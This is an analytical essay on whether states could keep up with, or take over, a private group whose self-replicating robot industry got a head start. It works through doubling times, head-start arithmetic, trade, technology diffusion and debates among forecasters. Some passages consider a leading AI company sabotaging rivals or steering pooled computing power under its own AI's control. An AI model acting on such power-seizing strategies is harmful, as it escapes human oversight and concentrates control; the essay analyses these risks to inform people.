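# Could states match or take over a private robot industry that got a head start?

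## What is the argument that incumbents would keep up?

A self-replicating industry is a set of automated mines, power plants and factories that can together build more of themselves with little human labour. A steelworks supplies a machine shop, the machine shop makes parts for robots and for the next steelworks, and other plants make the cement, cable and chips they all need, so no single machine has to copy itself. No such industry exists today. Ordinary factories already make machines for other factories, but each new factory needs workers, and factories can't produce those. If AI systems and robots could do the mental and physical work, that limit would disappear, and an industry could keep using its output to expand for as long as it had land, ore and energy.

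Suppose a firm or small group of people (the "private group") controls a self-replicating robot industry before anyone else has one, including existing states and large established firms (the "incumbents"). The head start is the time from when the private group's industry starts replicating to when the incumbents' industry does.

A state would have reason to worry, because military power rests on industrial capacity. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an automated economy would need no defence workers to build an arsenal and ever fewer soldiers to use it, so a small population could field more firepower than a large one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Binder has countries in mind, but a company with such an industry could also, in principle, arm itself without recruiting anyone who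 might refuse. Even if the company never turned its robots on its own government, ministers would be dealing with a firm that no longer needed the staff and suppliers through whom governments usually apply pressure.

### How fast such an industry could grow

Much depends on the doubling time, which is how long a self-replicating industry takes to double its productive capacity. Two pieces of work estimate it at about a year, assuming full automation but otherwise today's physical technology.

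Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a "rough research note" by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates in two ways how quickly industry could double. The first compares manufacturers' physical capital with the value they add each year. US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so if all that value were new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to a year or less, mainly because they expect very capable AI managers to get two to four times as much out of the same equipment.

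They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot working day and night at the pace of a good worker would earn perhaps $240,000 a year and costs about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But at that rate, new robot factories would also have to be built quickly, and that expense lengthens the payback time to between one and two years. Excluding the pay of human engineers and managers from the robot's price shortens it to about one year. They give this estimate less weight than their comparison of capital with output.

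Binder starts from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its output. For an economy with robots and chips in place of workers, he gets a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Those figures assume that everything beyond upkeep goes into growth. If the reinvestment rate, the share of output that goes into more capacity rather than consumption, is one half, his doubling time is 20 months.

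He also estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. The one-year figure is much longer because robots are a small part of the cost, and power stations, buildings and heavy machinery limit how fast the industry can grow. Even a tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips would hardly change his result. The one-year figure applies only to an industry that already has the right mix of plants, whereas today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time after AGI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four. A private group would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since one with a robot factory but no steelworks would have to buy steel like everyone else.

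The two estimates agree, but I wouldn't treat them as separate confirmations, because they use the same reasonable method, one roughly and the other carefully. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with the idea behind its capital calculation, and both calculations rest on US figures for how much plant it takes to produce a dollar's worth of goods.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. As robots get cheaper to make, each generation copies itself sooner, and they guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. Growth is called superexponential when its rate rises as the economy gets larger or more advanced. They estimate that the robot stock could eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. That estimate comes from the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats and deserves much less weight than the one-year estimate.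 Binder's analysis holds technology fixed, so growth does not accelerate in it.

Most economists do not think AGI would speed up growth significantly, as Davidson acknowledges in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, but objects that the estimate assumes AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities. Much of the disagreement is over whether machines will ever do all the work. Binder argues that even if humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people.

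### The premises

Even if a robot industry could double every year, a sceptic can answer that this doesn't show who would come out ahead, because that depends on each actor's share of total productive capacity, not its absolute size. Forethought gives the example of the American and British economies. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same exponential rate, it will stay eight times the size. Similarly, a private group that doubled every year for ten years would be about a thousand times larger, but its share would be unchanged if everyone else had done the same.

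The sceptical argument, laid out, has three premises:

1. **Access.** Incumbents can get AI and robots similar to the private group's.
2. **Base.** Incumbents start from far more factories, power stations, mines and workers.
3. **Pace.** Once they have the machines, incumbents' industry grows at least as fast as the private group's.

If all three hold, the private group's relative share does not rise.

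The gap in this argument is that its premises include no dates. During the head start, the private group's production capacity keeps doubling while the incumbents' does not, so the group's share rises. In Binder's illustration, a two-year head start means four times the production. Four times a ten-thousandth of world capacity is still very little, but a group that began with a fifth would end the two years level with everyone else combined. The sceptic therefore needs incumbents to get access early enough, and how early depends on both the size of the group's starting base and the doubling time.

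Incumbents' access depends on technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first user to others by sale, copying, leaks or independent invention. The private group might sell its machines or fail to keep them secret, but it might also manage to withhold them.

The pace premise has to hold despite the adoption lag, the delay between a technology becoming available to an actor and that actor using it widely. Binder treats such lags as negligible next to the uncertainty over when AGI arrives. That seems right for estimating the date of the explosion, but the lag matters in a contest between two growers, because three years is three doublings.

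Car plants and shipyards do not make robots until somebody converts them, so the advantage of a large industrial base depends partly on mobilization, in which a state redirects existing industry, labour and materials to an urgent purpose. One tool for this is the priority order, which a firm is legally required to fill before its other contracts.

The sceptic has another answer, which needs none of the three premises:

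4. **Takeover.** A state can take the private industry over.

A government could take over the industry by requisition, the compulsory taking of the use or ownership of property, usually in an emergency and with compensation, or by nationalization, the lasting transfer of a firm or industry into state ownership. In principle, it could do either without having any robots of its own. This premise depends on the legal powers governments hold, on how past takeovers went, and on whether officials would act while they still could. It is also less independent of the other three premises than it first appears. The longer a government waits, the more the private group's share matters, because a larger industry has more means of resisting. Even a successful takeover would not settle who inside the state controls the industry.

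### Where the argument comes from

In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) argued that futurists imagine too much self-sufficiency. One of his targets was the "local singularity", in which a small country or large corporation makes an advance that helps it make further advances, and grows big enough to take over everything before anyone can stop it. Hanson replied that the world's regions grow together because each region's innovations depend on advances elsewhere, and that when regions were isolated in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

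Separately from the argument about base and pace, Hanson claims that the private group would depend on suppliers, who would share its gains. That reasoning is weakest for a self-replicating industry, which needs suppliers less because it makes its own inputs. In a later paper, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson conceded that a small manufacturing plant able to copy itself in much less than a year could give a large and sudden cost advantage to the first commercial or military power to have one. He wrote that the suddenness would depend on the copying time, the leader's development lead, and whether product designs that exploited the new plants were ready. A doubling time of a year is too slow for the case he described, but Forethought's later, faster doublings would fit it.

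In late 2008 Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, in a series of blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very fast.) Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had about as good a head start on a general technology as anyone could want, but he lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson explained this by saying that tools need thousands of small insights to become effective, and that these accumulate across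 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson listed factors that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Leaked information, shared standards, dependence on one another's inputs and anti-trust action narrow it. Early wins that make later wins easier widen it, as do chances to grab a resource cheaply and defend it. Yudkowsky accepted every item, but gave the most weight to early wins and to a factor he added, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. That happens unusually quickly with factories that build factories, so Hanson's list, which he drew up to calm fears of a single winner, does not clearly support him here.

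Hanson gave under a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky to put the chance at over 10%. Neither number is an estimate for a firm whose factories visibly double once a year.

Yudkowsky had said that his argument would survive a two-year takeoff. Near the end of the exchange, Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Hanson's point is an early form of the takeover answer, and it applies better to mines and power stations than to software, because they are much harder to hide.

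In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow "complete world domination". A private group could become a serious problem for one state long before it had such a lead. In his essay on countries outgrowing the world, Davidson starts from Bostrom's definition and looks for a route that involves only faster growth, without aggression. He considers the diffusion of technology the strongest objection. In an appendix he calls it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a strong monopoly on frontier AI, physical machines that copy themselves very quickly, and a government that did not intervene.

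## When does a head start become a lasting gain in relative share?

Let P be the private group's initial stock of productive capital and S the incumbents', both in dollars. During a head start of L years, the group's stock doubles every T years while the incumbents' stays constant, so the group ends with P × 2^(L/T) and the incumbents still have S. The incumbents' industry then begins to replicate with the same doubling time. The ratio of the group's stock to the incumbents' has grown by a factor of 2^(L/T), and the group keeps that gain for as long as the two growth rates stay equal.

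The group doesn't have to overtake anyone for this to happen. A one-year head start with a one-year doubling time doubles its size relative to the incumbents, whether it began as a workshop or as a superpower. Overtaking takes longer, because the doublings during the head start have to make up the whole starting gap:

L ≥ T × log₂(S/P)

Here log₂(S/P) is the number of doublings that would turn P into S.

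### Against the United States and against the world

If the group starts with $1 trillion of capital, it needs 5.6 doublings to match the United States, which has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets (buildings, machinery and other long-lived things used in production). It needs 8.6 doublings to match everyone else on Earth, whose productive capital Davidson puts at about $400 trillion in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world. The group therefore needs head starts of 5.6 and 8.6 years if its capital doubles every year, or 5.6 and 8.6 months if it doubles every month.

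| Doublings during the head start | Group's capital | Share against $50 trillion | Share against $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | 2% | 0.25% |
| 2 | $4 trillion | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | $16 trillion | 24% | 4% |
| 6 | $64 trillion | 56% | 14% |
| 8 | $256 trillion | 84% | 39% |
| 9 | $512 trillion | 91% | 56% |

Both dollar totals are approximate. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) values all American fixed assets at $95.7 trillion at the end of 2025, including $76.7 trillion of structures and only $11.3 trillion of equipment. More than a third of the total is housing. Excluding housing, private owners had $35.9 trillion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025), and governments had $21.3 trillion, according to the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). Together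 these come to about $57 trillion, the nearest match to the round figure of $50 trillion.

Davidson got his $400 trillion by multiplying a world GDP of about $100 trillion by four. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so its share would be $100 trillion, close to the Federal Reserve's total including housing. His figure therefore counts the incumbents' homes, which won't be used to build robots. Without housing, the world's stock would be nearer $230 trillion, if other countries resemble the United States.

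These corrections matter less than they seem to. Going from $400 trillion to $230 trillion saves the group less than one doubling. Even going from American equipment alone to everything in America, including houses, only raises the requirement from 3.5 doublings to 6.6. But the head start needed is proportional to the doubling time, so if the true doubling time is two years instead of one, the group needs twice the head start.

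For the same reason, money helps the group less than one might expect. Davidson notes that spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would never buy a majority of the world's stock of it. If the group spent that much every year on top of replicating yearly, it would match $400 trillion after 7.4 years instead of 8.6.

The incumbents would also grow somewhat. If they doubled output about every 30 years, as countries have in recent history, the group would need 8.9 years. A more important simplification is the assumption that all of S starts replicating on the day the head start ends. An office block can't do that, and a state needs time to redirect even the factories that can, so in practice the group's ratio would keep rising for a while after the incumbents had the machines.

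### If one side reinvests more

The sceptic's third premise is that both sides grow at the same rate, but a private group could grow faster by consuming less and reinvesting more. Binder's doubling time is about 12 months if everything is reinvested and 20 months if half is. A few thousand owners could live very well on a small fraction of a trillion-dollar industry's output, whereas a state has a population to support.

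Suppose the group doubles every 12 months and the incumbents every 20. In one month the group completes 1/12 of a doubling and the incumbents 1/20. The difference is 1/30, so the ratio of P to S doubles every 30 months. Closing a gap of 400 to 1 takes 8.6 of those doublings, or about 22 years, with no head start. Closing a gap of 50 to 1 takes 14 years.

A head start narrows the gap much faster than a difference in reinvestment does. With yearly doubling, three years without competitors cut the group's disadvantage from 400 to 1 down to 50 to 1, and the difference in reinvestment then takes another 14 years to close the rest of the gap.

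| Group doubles every | Incumbents double every | Ratio doubles every | Time to close 400 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 months | 13 years | 112 years |
| 12 months | 15 months | 5 years | 43 years |
| 12 months | 20 months | 2.5 years | 22 years |
| 12 months | 24 months | 2 years | 17 years |
| 10 months | 20 months | 20 months | 14 years |
| 6 months | 12 months | 1 year | 8.6 years |
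| 1 month | 20 months | 32 days | 9 months |

The waiting time depends on the difference between two growth rates, so small changes in either can change it by decades. If growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested, doubling every 20 months with half reinvested implies doubling every ten months with all of it reinvested. Ten months is consistent with Binder's rounded figure of "roughly every year", but it cuts the wait from 22 years to 14.

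The 22-year figure is hard to believe anyway. Over that time the incumbents would double 13 times, to about 8,000 times today's stock, and the group would be just as large. The sunlight reaching the Earth is only about 9,000 times the energy that people now use, so two industries of that size would need more power than the planet receives, unless machines came to need much less energy.

It would also be very odd for the incumbents to keep consuming half their output, since they would eventually be consuming thousands of times what they do now. Binder estimates that giving the whole world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Incumbents who passed half their output to consumers would reach that level in a little over seven years, when the group would have narrowed the gap from 400 to 1 to about 54 to 1. After that, the incumbents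 could reinvest nearly everything without anyone going short. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output from the beginning, because their rivals would. So reinvesting a larger share than the incumbents might improve the group's position several-fold, but it probably wouldn't close a gap of hundreds to one.

A government can also slow the group's growth by taxing it. In the discussion under Forethought's essay, Davidson points out that a state can tax whatever foreign firms manufacture on its soil, and it can certainly tax its own firms. Suppose a tax took half of what the group would otherwise have reinvested, and the state put all of its own output into growth. The group would double every 20 months and the state every 12. A gain of three doublings, which the group might have needed three years to build up, would disappear in seven and a half years. That is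 slow for this race, but it means that whether the gain lasts depends on the tax rate.

### If growth speeds up

So far each side's growth rate has been fixed. Davidson's argument in Forethought's August 2025 essay starts from the opposite assumption. In his basic case, countries neither trade nor copy one another's technology, and each one's output follows the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that stands for how good the technology is. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. Output would become infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), which can't happen, so the formula only describes the period before physical limits take over.

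If two countries have the same k, the larger one grows faster from the first day and the gap between them keeps widening. Davidson's leader eventually produces more than 99% of world output. A private group with the same technology and 1/400 of the incumbents' size would grow 400 times more slowly. It would need a k 400 times higher to keep its share, and an even higher k to gain share.

When growth is exponential, any head start produces a permanent gain in relative share, even if the group is still small when the head start ends. When growth speeds up with size, the group keeps gaining share only if it is larger than the incumbents by the time they get the same technology. If it is still smaller, it starts to lose share.

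Davidson's formula probably overstates the advantage of size. If an industry worth $1 trillion doubled in a year, the same technology applied to $400 trillion would double in 22 hours, and nobody can build a steelworks in 22 hours. The formula corresponds to the fast end of Forethought's guess of one to five doublings of the stock for each doubling of the growth rate. Slower versions, with no limit on how short a doubling can get, give very different results for a group with $1 trillion facing $400 trillion:

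| Doublings of the stock that double the growth rate | Head start needed to draw level, starting from a yearly doubling rate | Edge in k needed to gain share with no head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | more than 400 times |
| 3 | 3.7 years | more than 7.4 times |
| 5 | 5.0 years | more than 3.3 times |
| Growth never speeds up | 8.6 years | any edge at all |

Accelerating growth helps the group while it is alone, but favors the incumbents once they join in, because they join with more capital. If growth speeds up quickly, the group could overtake the world in a year and a half, but a head start a few months shorter would bring it almost no lasting gain. If growth speeds up slowly, the group needs a longer head start to overtake the world, but loses less of the gain if it falls short.

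Davidson also describes the effect in terms of time. If two economies follow the same accelerating path and one is 50% larger, the larger one is 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. It stays 14 years ahead, but those years contain more and more growth. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. By the same reasoning, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as large if capital doubles monthly and 1.4 times as large if it doubles yearly. The calculation assumes that the economies differ only in how far along the same path they are. A private group would be ahead in technology but far behind in capital, so its lead in months depends on how much weight each is given.

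### Trade and the threshold of half

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. An actor's growth rate depends on its own output only if it makes its own inputs and keeps what it learns from making them to itself. If two countries buy each other's machines, better machine tools in one speed up factories in both. The growth rate then depends on the output of the whole trading bloc, and the members grow together.

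The United States produces about 25% of world output. As the largest single economy, it would eventually outgrow every other country in the basic case. But the rest of the world, with 75% of output, could trade among themselves as a bloc and outgrow the United States. Davidson's example leaves out any American lead by assuming that everyone gets the new technology at the same time. He concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off and still pull ahead.

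A country with less than half of the world economy can't easily bargain its way to a majority, either. If the United States refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so it couldn't demand terms that would give it a majority. Forethought adds that splitting the gains from trade so that everyone's share stays the same would seem natural and fair, and that the United States has not become a majority of the world economy in a hundred years of trade.

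Davidson nevertheless finds it plausible that the United States could pass half of world output through its lead in AI. He points to Britain, whose share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. The United States produces one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio rose eightfold, it would produce eight for every three, or 72% of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. I would put little weight on this, since Britain's rise took four centuries and began from a share of only 1%. Davidson also suggests that an alliance could pass half, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over 50%.

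A private group starting at a quarter of one percent is far below the threshold. Even an eightfold gain, as large as Britain's, would take it only to 2%. While it is small it also has to buy steel, chips and electricity from others, so it is part of the trading bloc it hopes to outgrow. One commenter on Forethought's essay suggested that the company could get round this by selling profitable ordinary products, spending the proceeds on materials and labour, and never selling its industrial technology. The company would then use the bloc's output to grow, without the bloc relying on the company's output for its own growth. That is the most favourable arrangement a small group could have, and it lasts only as long as the suppliers accept it.

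The threshold of half also depends on the incumbents acting as one bloc. If they stopped trading with one another, each would grow at the rate its own size allowed, and the group would only have to pass the largest. If the world's $400 trillion were split into four separate and equal blocs, the group would have to match $100 trillion, which takes 6.6 doublings instead of 8.6.

The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Davidson's main example is chips, whose supply chain runs through many countries. An American industry that cut itself off would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, already knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterward and be on course to outgrow the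 rest. It could also threaten a break to get a better trade deal, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell. He thinks a country might accept a short loss for lasting dominance when output is doubling every year or every few weeks.

That answer works because the loss falls equally on both sides and cancels out of the ratio. But if a private group broke with the world, it would lose nearly all of its suppliers, while the world would lose only one. If the group's output fell to a third while the incumbents' output barely changed, the group would lose 1.6 doublings of relative size, which is about 19 months at yearly doubling or seven weeks at monthly doubling. A group whose industry made everything it needed would lose nothing, but hardly any industry starts out that way.

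In the discussion under his essay, Davidson raised a related obstacle: a company that wants to grow as fast as possible needs the knowledge and machines of existing firms, which may ask for a large part of the gains. ASML, for example, could wait six months and deal with the company in second place. The leading company could try to replace ASML by going to its suppliers, but Davidson thinks this would delay it by many months. His critic replied that a company with far more capable AI than anyone else could buy ASML, poach its staff or bribe its board, and that few other suppliers have a monopoly like ASML's. Neither could point to a precedent. If suppliers kept half of the gains, the effect would be the same as if the company reinvested only half of its output, and by Binder's figures its doubling time would rise from 12 months to 20.

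Davidson doesn't consider trade or self-sufficiency a decisive objection. The objection he takes most seriously is diffusion, and because of it he adds another condition, that the leader must work hard to prevent copying. He also considers whether a winning bloc would hold together. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to form a bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could keep a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. Breaking apart is less of a problem for a company under firm control, and Davidson expects a company to be better than a country at turning down trades that would help its rivals.

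The leader also has to keep its large share after rapid growth ends. Even if it held 90% of world output, its growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology and resources, and the others could then catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming new resources while it was ahead, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Even taking a share of them proportional to its output, 90% in this case, would make its temporary lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of the new resources. A private group confined to one country's land and power supply may reach the limits to its growth sooner, while the incumbents still have plenty of room.

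A majority of world output also doesn't amount to control of the world. In an exchange that Davidson posted under the essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States can't dominate either, he wrote, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. Winter-Levy's point doesn't apply to the many states without nuclear weapons.

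### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson's appendix on a single company begins with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The company might get this monopoly by automating AI research first, then protect it by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules, or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive work, including the work done by AI, but own very little of the physical capital needed to act on it. It would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up in AI.

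Davidson "generously" assumes that the company has bought $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. To overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At Forethought's yearly doubling time, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, or 0.4% of the total. Davidson doubted that capital would double monthly so soon after AGI, which is partly why he thought the company's success plausible but unlikely.

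He explained the deadline in the discussion under Forethought's essay. Suppose the rest of the world gets equally good AI while it still has more capital than the company. In its next doubling, the rest of the world will build more machines than the company has ever built, and learn more from building them. It will then have better technology as well as more capital, so it will grow faster and the company will never catch up. This is the same tipping point at parity, caused here by manufacturing experience.

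The reasoning assumes that technological progress depends mainly on how many machines are built. Davidson came to doubt this because a company with much smarter AI might learn far more from each machine. He also noticed that the company would build its capital in many rounds, learning from each before starting the next, while the rest of the world would build the same amount in one round.

The first doubling could take longer than a month, as a commenter pointed out. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, a first doubling time of about 2.4 months would be enough. The capital would pass $400 trillion after almost exactly nine months, and by then it would be doubling about every ten days.

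The same commenter questioned the starting point, and Davidson added a note to the essay moving it to just after the "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without needing more hardware. Once that period ends, rivals can catch up in AI, and only then does the company lose its lead in thinking work. The company would therefore start with far more capable AI than he had first assumed, and would have had more time to experiment on robots. He now thought it more plausible that capital would double quickly enough.

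In the scenario he then considered most plausible, the company had a lead of about six months and about $250 billion of capital, which doubled in about a month at first and faster as the company grew. Reaching $400 trillion from there takes 10.6 doublings. If every doubling took a month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, about 4% of the total, so it can reach $400 trillion in time only if its growth accelerates. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings of capital, the company would get there in about five and a half months, and its capital would by then be doubling every week. If the growth rate doubled after every three, it would take four months, but capital would by then be doubling in less than three days. If physical limits kept the doubling time from falling below three weeks, it would take seven and a half months, which is longer than the lead.

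Davidson said he would still bet against the company on the economics alone, though less confidently than before. His critic thought even a small country could do it, and put the chance that AI systems would design something like self-copying microscopic machines within three months at between 5% and 50%. Neither had evidence about how fast factories could copy themselves under AI that doesn't yet exist, and the only estimates based on industrial data put the time at about a year. At that speed, the company would grow from $250 billion to about $350 billion in six months.

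## Would incumbents have access to the same AI and robots?

The head start lasts until incumbents can build machines as good as the private group's, so its length depends on how fast the group's technology reaches incumbents. Davidson says he is most uncertain about this, though he expects technology to spread by default.

### Why technology would spread

Copying technology is easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. Davidson cites DeepSeek-R1 as a recent example, a Chinese AI model whose developers copied and improved on American companies' training methods.

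A leader can also reveal a lot without meaning to. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that spends longer computing on harder questions, it showed a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output. Robots and chips are even harder to protect, because a rival only needs to get hold of one and take it apart.

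Companies would also spread the technology on purpose, because they would earn more that way. A company with very capable AI can sell a lot of cognitive work but has few factories, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI systems to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots stay in Germany and build the next generation there. The American government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose much of their revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

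Competing firms have little reason to withhold advanced machines from foreign buyers. When an American firm sells one to a German firm, both profit. Other German firms also learn something about how to build it, and nobody pays the United States for that knowledge. The sale makes America richer but lowers its share of future world output, so a government set on outgrowing the rest of the world would have to ban such sales or charge for the knowledge as well as the machine.

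A private group, by contrast, is a single seller, so it can refuse a sale because of what the buyer would learn from it. Davidson accepts that diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country. His argument therefore supports the sceptic mainly when the group has rivals who will sell what it withholds.

### How fast could outsiders copy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who thought a leading company could buy ASML, also disputed that others could keep up by copying the leader's products. In the same discussion under Forethought's essay, he argued that if the leader's research and industry ran at 100 times today's speed, engineers elsewhere would still take products apart at human speed. They would need months or years to copy a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. He expects that people wouldn't understand some of the designs at all, and that others would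 need manufacturing steps beyond human skill.

Davidson replied that if AI makes designing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying as much, because a copier starts with clues. He was assuming that both sides had powerful AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader did. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a comparable AI workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

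They then argued over how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo took his estimate from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In that scenario, when the leader's AI research runs at 100 times the human pace, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead would give the leader about a million times as much effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. On those assumptions, he found it plausible that Germany, using Chinese AI six months behind the frontier, would copy too slowly to catch up.

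These figures are for a scenario in which AI improves itself extremely fast. If it improves more slowly, six months is a much smaller gap, and Davidson's original argument is again almost as strong.

Kokotajlo also expects fewer secrets to escape. Secrets leak today because people know them, but once AI systems do the research, spies will find almost no human who knows anything worth stealing. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack. Davidson agreed about spying and hacking, but he suspects they account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling products and publishing results matter more.

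A group that neither sells nor publishes would close those channels too. But Kokotajlo's argument fits research in a data centre better than heavy industry. The group would need outside builders and equipment makers for its first mines and factories, and those firms would learn at least what they had supplied.

Incumbents might also hire the leader's own AI to copy the leader's products. Davidson thinks this depends on how the AI industry is organised:

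- **Two AI companies are level.** Each wants customers, so German firms can buy good AI for almost any purpose, including copying.
- **One AI company sells to manufacturers who own the new products.** It still gains by selling to copyists, because the manufacturers bear the loss.
- **One AI company develops the products itself.** It has a strong reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy them.

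A private group with its own robot industry fits the last case, which is the worst for incumbents. Kokotajlo expects such a company to keep its best AI for itself and sell its second-best, and expects its rivals' AI to be far worse than either.

### Which finishes first, the software or the factories?

By the end of the exchange, they disagreed about timing. Davidson expects the software intelligence explosion to run out of room for improvement. Followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and if building the factories takes many more years, they would have time to copy the robots and expand. Kokotajlo accepted that trailing nations might then almost catch up. But he expects the software explosion and the factory building to overlap, so that by the time rivals close a six-month gap in AI, the leader already has more than half of the world's output, weighted by how useful it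 is for further growth.

Kokotajlo's example was Israel with a six-month lead over the United States. Israel would be selling medicines, software and films to pay for raw materials, and its converted factories would be making cheap, effective robots. It would be months away from covering its desert with power plants and mines, while the Americans were still converting factories to build their first robots. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the United States, with more than ten times Israel's computing power, would probably catch up in AI quickly, but he kept the six-month lead as an assumption. A private group's lead would be similarly vulnerable if its rivals owned most of the chips.

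Davidson agreed that a leader who owned more than half of all physical capital within six months of the software levelling off could outgrow everyone else. He doubted that anyone could know whether capital would double in under three months so soon after the levelling off. He thought such fast doubling more plausible if the software explosion came late, because robots would have improved in the meantime. If capital doubles once a year, as industrial data support, it completes half a doubling in six months, and Kokotajlo's conclusion doesn't follow.

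Kokotajlo also argued that a leader with a six-month head start and far better AI would look for ways to slow its rivals down. He found it "all too plausible" that the leading company would urge the government to pool the country's computing power in one project to beat China, with the company's managers or AI in charge. Davidson thought this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. He thought that sabotaging rivals for years would give the leader a massive advantage, because suppliers like ASML could no longer wait a few months and deal with someone else. However, the pooling plan needs the government's consent, so it works only if officials misjudge what they are agreeing to.

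### Do leads survive when everyone speeds up?

The disagreement predates Forethought's essay. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a slower transition, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had described as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more, while many people thought no single project could get far ahead.

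Drawing on military history, he thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years one nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead. Technology companies often have leads of that length. One commenter objected that Germany in 1939 depended on imports, so it would soon have been unable to fight if it had been sent back to 1910. A private group's industry would have the same problem if it still bought essential parts from outside.

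Kokotajlo thought a project could stay ahead by hoarding ideas. Every project can use published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. He thought leaks would not speed up along with everything else, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single project.

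Christiano objected in the comments that firms do use each other's private inventions, by paying for them. He argued that a project that refuses to sell its inventions has less money for chips, energy and other people's technology, so it falls behind. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a project could avoid this by selling the service and keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine.

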